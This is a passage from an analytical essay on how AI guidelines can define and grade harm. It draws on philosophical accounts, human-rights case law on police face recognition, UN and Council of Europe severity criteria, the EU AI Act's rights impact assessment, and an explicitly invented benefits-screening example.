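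The second set of scores reverses the ranking, and other scores could produce any ranking of the three. This is a problem for the averages that Sawant and Stensrud prefer, and they leave the choice of scores to others. Medicine has established methods for scoring health, but nobody has a comparable scale for weighing a leaked message against a lost job.

Newer work extends the formulas, but someone still has to choose the action for comparison and score the outcomes. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with systems that make a series of decisions, and measures the share of people who do worse under an action that is better on average. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows how to estimate, within limits, how much harm an AI system believes its decisions cause.

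### Whether harm should count for more than benefit

Giving extra weight to harm, as λ does, is a natural way to express "first, do no harm". Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show that it can favour a higher risk of death. In their example, a player must choose between a gun with a bullet in one of six chambers and a gun with a bullet in one of seven. The second gun is safer. But if the two results are independent, switching to it has a 6/42 chance of saving the player's life and a 5/42 chance of killing a player who would have survived with the first gun. If killing counts twice as much as saving, switching scores 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the rule favours the first gun despite its higher risk of death.

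Gelman and Mikhaeil think the mistake is to treat the result of a spin as a fixed fact about the player. If one compares the chances of survival first and applies the weights afterwards, the safer gun is the better choice. They contrast this with two snakebite antidotes that fail at the same rates, each in people with a different genetic condition. Switching antidotes would kill particular patients whom the old one would have saved, so giving harm extra weight makes more sense. A drafter who wants a rule that does this therefore has to know whether a system's errors are random or always affect the same people. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) likewise develops a theory of counterfactuals that does not assume every outcome is determined in advance.

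Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend giving extra weight to harm. They prove that doing so satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice, provided that people's preferences cover what would have happened under the alternatives as well as what did happen. They also apply the numbers from the gun example to bail decisions. Without bail, 5 in 6 released defendants avoid rearrest, and with cash bail 6 in 7 do. On the same assumption of independence, bail prevents the rearrest of about 14% of defendants but causes the rearrest of about 12%. A judge could reasonably give more weight to the harm that the state causes. The proof shows that such a judge need not be irrational, but it does not show that anyone ought to weight harm this way.

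When the outcome is death, the best policy under a standard that gives extra weight to harm will generally lead to more deaths than one that maximizes average survival, as Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) note in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*. Their later *Rejoinder* (2024) argues that the two approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. Where they differ, a drafter who gives extra weight to harm accepts more deaths overall so that the policy itself causes fewer, and should say so.

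### Doing without the notion of harm

The philosopher Ben Bradley draws a more radical conclusion from the hard cases. In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), he calls the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposes replacing it with "more well-behaved notions". He considers the counterfactual comparative account the most plausible account of harm, but thinks that cases of pre-emption and failing to help refute it.

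Hanna defends the counterfactual account against both problems, but De Villiers-Botha (2018), in another article called *Harm*, argues that this defence fails. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, answers five objections, including the non-identity problem. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* proposes a new account and argues that it has significant advantages over both the counterfactual account and accounts based on causation. Beckers and colleagues think philosophers got into difficulty partly because they relied on causation without defining it. They have a good case on pre-emption, but the drowning soldier example suggests that defining causation is not enough.

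Bradley's proposal to drop the concept of harm is more practical than it sounds. California's SB 53 relies mostly on deaths, serious injuries and property damage, and would lose little without the word "harm". But if a general guideline replaced "harm" with "making people worse off", its writers would still have to choose a baseline, which is the hardest part.

### What speaks for each choice in a guideline

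The counterfactual comparative account suits decisions about whether to introduce a system, such as a hospital's choice between software and doctors, because the realistic alternative is usually known. It is a poor basis for rules about responsibility, since it excuses anyone whose victim would have suffered the same loss anyway.

Shiffrin's account suits rules on physical injury and consent. A company that adopted it could not deny that a user's broken arm was a harm by pointing out that the product had also made the user rich. Hanser's account would work well for incident records if the drafter expanded its list of goods whose loss counts as harm, because people can record a loss before anyone has established what caused it.

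The formula by Richens and colleagues is best for systems that choose among a few well-understood actions, such as drug doses. The definition by Beckers and colleagues fits investigations after an accident, when the facts are mostly known and the parties disagree about what the victim could expect. That definition becomes very hard to compute with many variables, though. Bradley's approach works for numerical thresholds, which can be defined by listing the losses that count.

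For a general guideline, Feinberg's account is the best starting point. People without training in philosophy or statistics can apply it, it separates harm from passing distress, and it lets the drafter list the interests that count. The drafter has to add a baseline that deals with the hard cases, for example:

*An AI system harms a person if it causes a setback to one of the interests listed below. A setback means that the interest fares worse than it would have done without the system, or worse than the person was entitled to expect. It is no defence that another person or system would have caused the same loss, or that someone later made up for it.*

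This wording covers the drone, the cloned voice, the refunded fraud and the patient whose tumour a doctor would have found. A company does no harm by never offering free tutoring, but it may do harm by breaking a contract to provide it. Under this wording, the blind child has not suffered harm, so a drafter who disagrees needs a separate rule for choices about who will be born. A system that causes a small loss to stop someone else from causing a larger one does harm, and whether that harm is acceptable depends on the guideline's rule about justification.

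The rejected applicant was not harmed by not getting the job, because she could not have got it anyway. Whether the discrimination itself harmed her depends on whether equal treatment is among the interests listed in the account of harm.

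## How to derive harms from a list of rights

Defining harm as a setback to interests requires a list of interests, and anyone who writes that list from scratch has to defend every item on it. States have already negotiated lists of human rights, and most of these rights protect interests. But lawyers who apply them usually start by asking whether an interference was justified, not whether anyone is worse off. An unjustified interference can leave a person almost no worse off, and people can suffer heavy losses without anyone violating their rights.

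### The procedure

1. Choose the instrument. A guideline for a European company could use the EU Charter, and one meant for the whole world could use the Universal Declaration.
2. Name the right and its article. Several rights may apply to the same system.
3. Ask whether the system interferes with the right. Courts set a low bar here, because the justification comes later.
4. Ask whether the interference is lawful. It needs a basis in law, and the rules must be public and clear enough for people to foresee how officials will use them.
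5. Ask whether it has a legitimate aim. For the right to private life, the European Convention accepts aims such as public safety, the prevention of crime and the protection of other people's rights.
6. Ask whether it is necessary and proportionate. British courts ask whether the aim is important enough to limit a right, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether a less intrusive measure would do, and whether the result strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community.

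If the answer at step 4, 5 or 6 is no, the interference is a violation. The order matters because a court that finds an interference unlawful does not need to ask whether it was proportionate.

The last three steps apply to qualified rights, which the state may limit for good reasons. In the European Convention, these include private life, freedom of expression and freedom of assembly. The EU Charter has one general clause on limits, Article 52, which sets similar conditions and also requires any limit to preserve the essence of the right.

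Interference with an absolute right can never be justified. The main example is the ban on torture and on inhuman or degrading treatment. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), police had threatened a kidnapper with severe pain, hoping to find a missing boy alive. The European Court of Human Rights still found a violation. A police force that had a chatbot make the same threat could not defend itself by pointing to the life it hoped to save. With an absolute right, the parties therefore dispute step 3, which here means whether the treatment was bad enough to count as inhuman or degrading.

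Some rights fit neither group. The Convention's right to liberty, for instance, has its own closed list of exceptions, which includes arrest on reasonable suspicion of a crime.

Courts developed these steps for states, so a company has to adapt steps 4 and 5. It can treat an interference as lawful if the interference complies with the law and with a published policy that tells people when the company will use the system on them. The drafter should also write a short list of acceptable aims, such as preventing fraud or protecting other users. Without that list, the company could justify almost any interference by citing "business needs".

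### Face recognition in South Wales

*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (Court of Appeal, 2020) is a good case to practise on because the judges went through every step, including some they could have skipped. The force had used live face recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. Cameras scanned passers-by, and software compared each face with a watchlist of a few hundred people. If there was no match, the system deleted the data almost at once. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, walked near a police camera van in a Cardiff shopping street and later attended a protest near another. He was not on any watchlist, and no officer spoke to him.

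Bridges relied on the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply through the Human Rights Act 1998. He had also relied on freedom of expression and assembly, but he dropped that part of the claim.

A lower court had held that the police interfere with private life as soon as they capture and process someone's biometric data, even for a moment and even though anyone in the street can see the person's face. On that view, each scan was an interference, and the force may have scanned around 500,000 faces.

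The two courts disagreed about lawfulness. The lower court was satisfied with the data protection statute, a government code of practice and the force's own policies. The Court of Appeal found no rules in these documents on who could be on a watchlist or where the police could put the cameras. One document allowed the police to list "persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone they were interested in. Another only described the events where the police had already used the system. The court concluded that this gave individual officers too much discretion, so the interference was a violation.

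The judges also considered proportionality, though they did not need to, because the parties had argued about it. Nobody disputed that the aim was important or that face recognition served it, and Bridges's lawyers made no argument about less intrusive measures, so the remaining question was whether the police had struck a fair balance. The deployment in the shopping street had led to two arrests, and the deployment near the protest had identified a woman who had made a false bomb report the year before. The judges considered the impact on Bridges negligible and found the use of the system proportionate.

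His lawyers wanted the court to count everyone whose face the police had scanned. The judges answered that a very slight impact does not become weightier because other people experience it too: "It is not a question of simple multiplication." They left open whether a court should count everyone when someone challenges a general policy. A guideline that adds up small losses to many people, such as a billing error that takes two euros from each of a million customers, therefore goes further than this judgment, and whoever writes it should make that clear.

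Bridges also won on equality law, again without anyone having to show a loss. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020), the police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges noted that there was no clear evidence of such bias.

### A different route to a violation

The outcome of *Glukhin v. Russia* (European Court of Human Rights, 2023), the case of the man who demonstrated alone on the Moscow metro, depended on necessity. According to the judgment, he had carried a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist. Police found pictures of this online, identified him within two days and arrested him on the metro a few days later. Russian law did not require police to record their use of face recognition, so he could not prove they had used it. The judges accepted that they had, because the government neither denied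 it nor offered another explanation.

The court had "strong doubts" about whether Russian law was clear enough, but did not decide the case on that ground. It assumed that the police were trying to prevent crime, then weighed the seriousness of the intrusion against that of the offence. Live face recognition requires the highest level of justification, and Glukhin had only failed to notify the authorities of a peaceful protest that endangered nobody. The court awarded him 9,800 euros for non-financial damage.

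A court can find a violation because an intrusion is too severe for its purpose, as in the Moscow case, or because the rules governing it are too vague, as in the Cardiff case. Only the first kind of finding depends on what happened to the person.

In September 2024 the Metropolitan Police published a policy that limits live face recognition to three kinds of use, such as at crime hotspots, and sets criteria for watchlists. The High Court dismissed a challenge to the policy in April 2026, finding that it did not have the gaps that the Court of Appeal had criticised in the South Wales case (*Press Summary*, 2026). The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate. Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial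 use of facial recognition* that the claimants were expected to appeal.

If the judgment stands, a Londoner whose face the police scan and delete has much the same experience as Bridges had in Cardiff, and neither person is noticeably worse off. But the scan in London doesn't violate the requirement of lawfulness, because the police force's rules are different.

Shaun Thompson, one of the London claimants, had the opposite experience to Bridges. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes how in February 2024 the system matched Thompson, a volunteer community worker, with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers doubted they had the right man but still detained and questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He was angry and distressed, and has since feared it will happen again. Because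 he also lost his freedom for a while, he suffered more than what Feinberg calls a hurt.

Thompson suffered a setback, but no court has decided whether the stop violated his rights. The stop happened under an older policy, and he withdrew that part of his claim in return for a payment. A court did find a violation in Bridges's case, although there was almost no setback.

### Harms and wrongs

Philosophers draw a similar line between harms and wrongs, but research on AI often ignores it. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) reports that the "overwhelming majority" of articles on algorithmic harm do not define harm. The paper gives no count, so this is an informed impression. Most articles that do define harm adopt Feinberg's idea of a setback to interests but overlook his separate notion of a wrong, which is unjust and morally indefensible treatment.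 Some merge the two and define harm as a wrongful setback.

Keeping them apart gives four combinations.

| | Wronged | Not wronged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed | An algorithm gives Black patients less extra care because it treats the cost of past care as a measure of illness | An automated system justifiably selects an employee for a layoff |
| Not harmed | A biased system rejects a qualified applicant for a job she would have turned down | A fair system rejects an applicant who has already accepted a better job |

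The cases in the table come from Diberardino and colleagues, except for the fairly rejected applicant, which was added to complete it. They argue that someone who treats harm and wrong as the same thing will overlook both the layoff and the unwanted job. The company treated the laid-off employee fairly, but he still lost his income. They make the same point about a cancer-screening tool that misses a tumour although everyone followed best practice. Nobody wronged the patient, but the patient still needs help.

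In the ethicist John Banja's example of the unwanted job, a company rejects an applicant for discriminatory reasons, but she dislikes the company and accepts an offer elsewhere. The company has treated her unjustly, even though the discrimination does not set back her interests. The example shows a wrong without harm only if the rejection has no other effect on her. If she learns the reason and stops applying to similar companies, she has suffered a setback. Feinberg thought that few wrongs do no harm at all.

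Diberardino and colleagues go further and say that the hospital algorithm also wronged the white patients it favoured, because it treated them unjustly. This is harder to accept because, although the system was unjust, it isn't clear what complaint a white patient who received extra care could make on his own behalf.

Their practical argument is stronger. Someone who has been wronged has a claim against whoever did it, but someone who has only been harmed may not have a claim against anyone. A company that treats every complaint as a "harm" can therefore understate what it owes. They advise developers not to build a system if they can reasonably expect it to wrong people, and otherwise to reduce foreseeable harms.

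A violation is a legal finding, so it differs slightly from a wrong in this moral sense. Many people would hesitate to say that South Wales Police treated Bridges unjustly, since the officers did nothing to him and had put up notices about the cameras. The violation was that the force's rules were too vague. A guideline that uses the word "violation" therefore commits the company to the courts' standard, which can be stricter than ordinary moral judgement.

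### Three possible meanings of harm

A drafter who starts from rights has to decide whether "harm" means any interference with a right, only a violation, or a setback to an interest that a right protects. The choice affects whether most of the cases count as harm.

| Case | Any interference | Only a violation | Setback to a protected interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police scan Bridges's face and delete the data | Harm | Harm | No harm |
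| Police stop Thompson by mistake | Harm | Undecided | Harm |
| Police lawfully arrest a wanted man after a correct match | Harm | No harm | Harm, but justified |
| A company justifiably lays off an employee | No harm | No harm | Harm, but justified |
| A biased system rejects an applicant for a job she does not want | Harm | Harm | No harm |

Counting every interference as harm makes incidents easier to record, because the people recording them can usually tell that a system has processed someone's data or blocked someone's post, and they don't have to judge whether the interference was justified. But it produces far too many harms. In South Wales there would have been one for practically every face the police scanned, and the total would not have shown that hardly any of these people noticed anything. This approach also misses the layoff. The EU Charter, for example, protects workers only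 against unjustified dismissal, so a justified layoff doesn't interfere with that right.

Counting only violations reserves the word "harm" for serious complaints, which suits a guideline meant mainly to state what a company must never do. But it leaves out everyone whose loss was justified, including the man who is lawfully arrested and the patient whose tumour went unnoticed. A company using this definition would have no reason to record or reduce such losses. The definition also makes harm depend on how well an organisation writes its policies. As far as lawfulness goes, the Metropolitan Police could make harmful scans harmless by publishing better rules. And in a case like Thompson's, nobody can say whether there was harm until a court rules, which may never happen.

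A definition based on setbacks avoids these problems because it separates whether someone is worse off from whether that was justified. The layoff counts as a harm because losing a livelihood sets back an interest that the right to work protects, even though the right does not forbid this particular layoff. The drawback is that the definition no longer counts Bridges, the applicant who did not want the job, or anyone whose loss concerns an interest that no right covers as harmed.

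Setbacks are the best choice for a general guideline, provided a separate rule forbids violations. Under that rule, the company is accountable for the biased rejection even though it did not make the applicant worse off.

### What theories of rights say about the choice

Whether it makes sense to look for an interest behind each right depends on what rights are for. The account that fits best comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a person has a right when some aspect of their well-being is reason enough to put other people under a duty. If he is correct, a drafter can take any right on the list, ask which aspect of well-being justifies it, and record it as an interest.

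Raz adds that a right can also serve people other than its holder. A journalist's freedom of expression matters partly because the public needs the news. If a platform's filter wrongly removes an accurate report, the readers may lose more than the journalist does, so a guideline should include their setback as well.

Henry Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980) helps derive particular harms from an interest. Shue says that a right entitles people to demand that society guarantee their enjoyment of something against "standard threats", meaning dangers that are common and that society can do something about. An AI guideline could therefore list the setbacks that AI systems commonly cause and that developers can guard against. Voice-cloning fraud has become a standard threat since 2015, so the list needs regular review. But Shue's test is better for choosing examples and precautions than for defining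 harm, because someone injured by a delivery robot in a freak accident has still been harmed.

Will theories of rights, by contrast, hold that rights protect the holder's choices, whether or not those choices are good for them. In the version made famous by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, someone who has a right controls someone else's duty and can insist on it or waive it. If a company trains a model on someone's photographs without asking, it overrides their choice, and on this view that matters even if the person is no worse off.

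A drafter could respond by listing control as an interest. But then every violation of such a right would automatically be a setback, and the definition would lose its intended distinction between violations and setbacks. Will theories also fit human rights instruments rather badly. The instruments give rights to babies, who cannot insist on or waive anything, and they include the right not to be enslaved, which nobody can waive. Anyone working from these lists therefore has good reason to prefer Raz's view.

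Arthur Ripstein presents a harder case in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006). An intruder lets himself into your home while you are out, naps in your bed on sheets he brought, and leaves no trace. You never find out and you lose nothing, but he has clearly wronged you. The AI equivalent would be an employee who has an agent search a stranger's private photographs out of curiosity and then delete its records of the search. If harm means a setback, a rule against harm does not cover either case. Ripstein concludes that harm cannot be the only basis for prohibiting conduct. His argument is a convincing reason to have the separate rule against violations, but not to call the nap a harm.

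### From rights to a list of interests

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Donahoe and Metzger, 2019, *Journal of Democracy*) matches articles of the Universal Declaration with common worries about AI. The first two columns of the table give a shortened version of its list. The other two add an interest that the rights protect and an example of a setback to that interest.

| Rights in the Universal Declaration | Worry about AI | Interest | Example of a setback |
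|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination (Article 2) | Biased data and decisions | Fair access to jobs, loans and services | A biased model refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it |
| Life and security (Article 3) | Autonomous weapons | Staying alive and unhurt | A drone kills a civilian |
| Remedy and due process (Articles 8–11) | Decisions that nobody can explain or contest | Freedom from mistaken punishment | A wrong risk score keeps a defendant in jail |
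| Privacy (Article 12) | Loss of control over personal data | Keeping sensitive facts from people who could misuse them | A leaked diagnosis costs someone a job |
| Expression (Article 19) | Algorithms that filter or rank content | Being able to speak and to find information | A filter hides a shop owner's lawful posts from customers |
| Assembly and political participation (Articles 20–21) | Damage to civic and political life | Taking part in politics without fear | Face recognition frightens someone away from a protest |
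| Work and standard of living (Articles 23 and 25) | Automation of jobs | Keeping a livelihood | A system selects an employee for a layoff |

The wording of each interest affects which rights violations count as harms. Suppose a system rejects an applicant because of her religion, but she also lacked the required licence. If the interest behind non-discrimination is fair access to jobs, she has suffered no setback to that interest, and so no harm. If the drafter writes "equal treatment" instead, every act of discrimination is a harm by definition. Both wordings are defensible, but "fair access" keeps harm distinct from wrong, and the rule against violations still covers her case.

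Due process raises the same issue. A court can violate a defendant's right to a fair hearing and still give him the sentence that a fair hearing would have produced, which leaves him no worse off. Such rights protect people mostly by making mistakes less likely, so many violations do no harm in the individual case.

The result could read as follows in a guideline for a European company:

*A setback to an interest on this list is a harm, even if the law permits it. Whoever causes it must be able to justify it. Separately, nobody may use this system in a way that violates the European Convention on Human Rights, or would violate it if a state did the same thing, whether or not anyone is worse off.*

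The Convention does not directly bind companies. The phrase "if a state did the same thing" lets a company use the courts' decisions about police and public authorities as a standard for its own conduct, with the adaptations to lawfulness and aims.

### Are rights any clearer than harm?

Donahoe and Metzger give four reasons for governing AI through human rights. Rights put the human being at the centre of any assessment, and they cover both what happens to people and how decisions about them are made. They also assign duties to governments and responsibilities to companies, and they are recognised worldwide in a way that no company's own principles can match. Kate Jones's 2023 paper for Chatham House makes a similar case. For someone writing a definition of harm, the useful parts are an agreed list of rights, decades of decided cases and a named duty-holder.

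Donahoe and Metzger also argue that governments would probably not agree on anything as good if they started again today. They observe that even states that ignore human rights often describe their conduct in the language of rights. This is a sensible reason not to invent a new list, but the habit shows only that the language has prestige. Those states may not accept what it requires.

The obvious objection is that rights are abstract too. "Private life" is hardly more precise than "harm", and the European Court of Human Rights says in *Glukhin* that the term cannot be defined exhaustively. Rights also conflict with each other and with the public interest. Donahoe and Metzger concede that governments interpret and implement human rights in "vastly different ways", which weakens their claim of a global consensus, since there is much less agreement on what each right requires than on which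 rights belong on the list.

The usual reply is that courts settle the content of rights. The face-recognition cases largely support this. In 2020 the Court of Appeal told the police that their rules had to make clear who could be on a watchlist and where they could use the cameras. By 2024 the Metropolitan Police had a policy with detailed criteria for both, and in 2026 the High Court checked it against the earlier judgment. "Do no harm" has not produced anything comparable for AI developers. Courts also have a method for handling conflicts, since they must explain why one interest gives way to another when they decide whether a balance is fair.

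But courts often disagree, even about the same facts. The lower court and the Court of Appeal read the same South Wales documents and reached opposite conclusions. In another case, British police kept records on John Catt, a regular peace demonstrator with no convictions. The UK Supreme Court ruled this lawful in 2015, but the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in 2019, so a drafter who relied on the Supreme Court in the years between would have had the wrong answer.

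Courts have also decided far more about police cameras than about chatbots, hiring tools or credit models. The Universal Declaration has no court, so the case law comes from treaties based on it. A company that operates in many countries may find that courts disagree. The reply is therefore good for privacy and police surveillance in Europe, but much weaker for most products that AI companies sell.

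A drafter can partly address this by adding a short list of decided cases to the guideline, with the court and year of each, and updating it when a higher court overturns one. Where no court has ruled, the drafter can write a few invented cases with verdicts and reasons. Readers will then at least know how the company understands the right, and can object if they disagree.

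## How to grade a harm, with a worked example

A company can use a list of interests to decide whether its system has harmed someone, but it also needs a way to judge how serious the harm is. An employer that receives 200 complaints about a hiring system in one week has to decide which to deal with first. The numerical thresholds in California and New York don't help it choose, because all 200 complaints fall far below them. The main methods for grading harms of this size build on three criteria that the UN gave companies in 2011.

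### Scale, scope and remedy

Under the UN's Guiding Principles, the severity of an impact on human rights depends on its scale, its scope and its "irremediable character". An official guide from the following year, the United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), explains the terms:

- Scale is how grave the impact is.
- Scope is how many people it affects or will affect, including people it reaches only later, as environmental damage often does.
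- Irremediability is any limit on restoring people to a situation at least as good as the one they were in before, or equivalent to it.

Money counts as a remedy only to the extent that it restores people to the position they were in before the harm. A refund corrects a two-euro billing error, but no payment can fully make up for a night wrongly spent in a cell. Delay can also make a harm harder to remedy. If an employer takes a long time to correct unfair dismissals, some of the workers will have moved away for other jobs and will be harder to reinstate.

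An impact needs only one of these characteristics to count as severe. A single death clearly should count, even though its scope is the smallest possible. But read literally, the rule would also make a trivial impact severe if it reached enough people. The UN's own example is more serious than that, an impact that fundamentally affects the welfare of a whole community. A drafter who adopts the criteria should therefore state how far the number of people affected can raise a grade on its own.

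The UN uses severity mainly to decide what a company should do first. A company that cannot deal with all its impacts at once should start with the most severe and those that would become irreversible if it waited. Severity here is relative to the company's other impacts, so a bank's worst problem might rank near the bottom at an arms manufacturer. A ranking cannot trigger a fixed duty, such as switching a system off, so a guideline with such a duty also needs severity levels with fixed descriptions.

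Probability also matters for harms that have not happened yet, but less than in ordinary risk management. According to the United Nations, a low probability cannot by itself justify giving a severe impact lower priority. The grade covers risks to people, so it excludes the likely cost of a lawsuit to the company.

### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) adapts these criteria to AI. HUDERIA is a method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Public bodies and companies can choose to use it, and states that join the Council's AI convention may use another method. HUDERIA has four parts: an analysis of the system's context, consultation with people the system may affect, the assessment itself, and a plan to reduce harm and provide remedies.

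The assessment uses the UN's three criteria and probability, and adds questions that make them easier to apply. For scale, the team asks who would suffer the harm most acutely, because two months without income is much worse for someone with no savings. For reversibility, it asks how much effort recovery would take, which also varies from person to person. For scope, it considers how long the impact lasts and what proportion of each group it reaches, which HUDERIA calls exposure. For example, fifty wrongful refusals affect few people in a large city, but if all fifty fall on a community of 200, they affect a quarter of it.

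HUDERIA also includes "zero questions", which help a team decide whether to build or use the system at all. One is whether existing technologies and processes would solve the problem better, which leads the team to consider the marginal risk that AI adds. This makes current practice the baseline, which is sensible for a purchasing decision but lenient if current practice is bad.

The Council of Europe lets the authorities or the project team choose how to combine the four variables, whether with scores, a matrix or rules in words. For human rights, it suggests that a method may account for both grave effects on a few people and slight effects on many. For democracy and the rule of law, it suggests considering widespread and long-lasting effects. This flexibility makes HUDERIA easy to adopt in countries with different laws, but it also means that two teams could both follow it and grade the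 same system differently.

### Four levels for each right

Alessandro Mantelero, a law scholar in Turin, offers a more definite method in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (May 2026). He wrote this note for the European Commission's research department to advise researchers who apply for EU funding for projects that use AI. It includes a statement that it is not official EU guidance.

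Under the note, researchers rate each right separately, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. They grade likelihood and severity as low, medium, high or very high, based on how probable the harm is, how many people are at risk, how gravely it would affect them and how difficult it would be to reverse. They do not convert the grades into numbers or average the results across rights.

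*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) rates likelihood by combining probability and exposure, and severity by combining gravity and the effort needed to reverse the harm. A four-by-four table then combines likelihood and severity to give the risk to each right. Mantelero allows no trade-offs between rights, so a small impact on privacy cannot make up for a large one on equality.

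The UN treats the number of people affected as part of a harm's severity, whereas Mantelero treats it as part of likelihood, and this difference can change the result. If a system ruins one user in 10,000, the low exposure lowers the likelihood on Mantelero's method, and perhaps the overall risk. The UN would treat the ruin of that one user as severe whatever happens to the others. The UN's approach is safer for a general guideline because it makes it harder to excuse a harm by pointing to the many people who were unharmed.

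Rijo also describes the note's warning against relying on a data protection assessment, which EU law already requires for risky uses of personal data. Such an assessment covers other rights in theory but gives them little attention in practice. A company that asks its privacy team to grade a hiring system will probably get a good account of the privacy risks but little detail on the risk of discrimination.

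### Risk in the AI Act

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The Act often refers to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it does not define harm or explain how to combine probability with severity.

Article 27 will soon require certain users of high-risk AI systems, whom the Act calls deployers, to carry out such an assessment of a system's impact on fundamental rights before they start using it. They include public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what specific harms it could cause, what human oversight it will have, and what they will do if those harms occur.

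The duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The Commission published the draft template on 16 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and report the results to the authority that supervises the market. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found from interviews with providers, deployers and experts that many people who work with high-risk AI do not know how to assess these risks systematically.

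Many lawyers doubt that anyone can put a number on harm to a right. The Commission itself concluded in 2021 that the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, disagree in part. They argue in an August 2026 paper that a reading based on rights and a quantitative one can fit together, in four steps:

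1. The Act bans some systems, regulates others and leaves the rest alone. Sorting them requires some way of comparing risks.
2. A comparison needs an order but no common unit. Whenever a court decides that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business, it ranks two interests, and over many cases an order emerges.
3. Severity comes first. Multiplying severity by probability gives an extreme but very unlikely harm a low score. Yet the Act bans most police use of live face recognition in public places without asking how probable the harm is.
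4. Regulators then weigh the risk against the system's purpose and against the costs of regulation. The Act bans emotion recognition at work, for example, but permits it for medical or safety reasons.

The third step is convincing and matches the UN's view. The second is optimistic, because courts rank interests in particular circumstances, and in the case of the peace demonstrator John Catt, two courts ranked them in opposite ways on the same facts. The fourth step suits legislators better than people who write guidelines. If a company lets its own costs influence the grade, a harm that is expensive to prevent will look smaller than it is. Purpose and cost bear on whether the harm is justified, which is a separate question.

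Gasiola and colleagues also warn of "risk hacking", in which a company chooses whichever meaning of probability or severity gives the lowest result. Companies have a reason to do this because they often assess their own systems, and in some areas the Act lets them keep a system out of the high-risk category if they find no significant risk. For instance, if probability means past frequency, a company that collects no data on harm can report a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

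### An invented city

This case and all its numbers are invented. A city pays benefits to 100,000 people and replaces its manual fraud check with an AI model. In one year the model screens all of them and suspends payments to 1,000 people for eight weeks each while staff investigate. The staff find that 800 of these people are entitled to benefits and 200 are not. Each of the 800 goes without 250 euros a week and receives the missing 2,000 euros at the end. The letter announcing the suspension gives no reason.

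During the same year, staff also apply the old check to the same files without acting on the results. It would have wrongly suspended 1,350 people, including 500 of the 800. The city can make this comparison because an office can put one file through two procedures, whereas a hospital can't give one patient two treatments and compare them.

| Baseline | Entitled people who are worse off | Entitled people who are better off |
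|---|---|---|
| The old check | 300 | 850 |
| No check | 800 | 0 |

A city official who wants to defend the model will cite the first row. The model makes 550 fewer mistakes than the old check, and the 500 people whom both would have suspended are no worse off. A claimant who could not pay the rent will prefer the second row, because the city did not pay her the money it owed.

The baseline wording recommended earlier supports the claimant. Under that wording, people suffer a setback if they fare worse than they were entitled to expect, even if something else would have caused the same loss. All 800 have therefore suffered harm. The first row still matters for deciding whether to go back to the old check, which would be a mistake if nothing else were wrong with the model. The city should publish both rows and should not subtract the 850 from the 300, since they are different people.

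### Who counts as harmed

| Meaning of harm | People harmed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setback to a protected interest | 1,000, of whom 800 wrongly | They lost eight weeks' income |
| Any interference with a right | 100,000 | The city processed their data |
| Only a violation of a right | Anywhere from none to 100,000 | It depends on what a court decides |

The first row includes the 200 people who were not entitled to benefits, because they lost income too. Assuming the city's rules allow this suspension, their loss is a justified harm, like the harm to a wanted man when the police lawfully arrest him. A drafter who finds this odd can describe the interest as "income to which a person is entitled", which reduces the number to 800.

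Counting interferences is as uninformative here as it was in South Wales, because the count would still be 100,000 even if the city's model made no mistakes.

The number of violations depends on which rights a court considers and how it judges the city's justification. If the rules are clear and the court finds both the screening and the suspensions proportionate, there may be no violations. If the court finds it disproportionate to stop payments before anyone has checked the model's result, the suspensions violated the rights of at least the 800. If the rules on the model are too vague to be lawful, as the police's rules were in Cardiff, the violation could extend to everyone the city screened.

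Discrimination makes the count harder still. Suppose that 20,000 of the claimants belong to an ethnic minority.

| Group | Claimants | Wrongly suspended | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 20,000 | 480 | 2.4% |
| Everyone else | 80,000 | 320 | 0.4% |

Members of the minority are six times as likely as everyone else to lose their payments by mistake. The city wrongly suspended 480 of them and would have suspended 80 at the rate for everyone else, so the difference accounts for 400 suspensions. Nobody can tell which 400. A court could therefore regard the 480 as victims of discrimination, or all 20,000 who faced the higher risk. The statistics alone would not settle the case, but the European Court of Human Rights accepts reliable figures as initial evidence of indirect discrimination, after which the government has to justify the difference.

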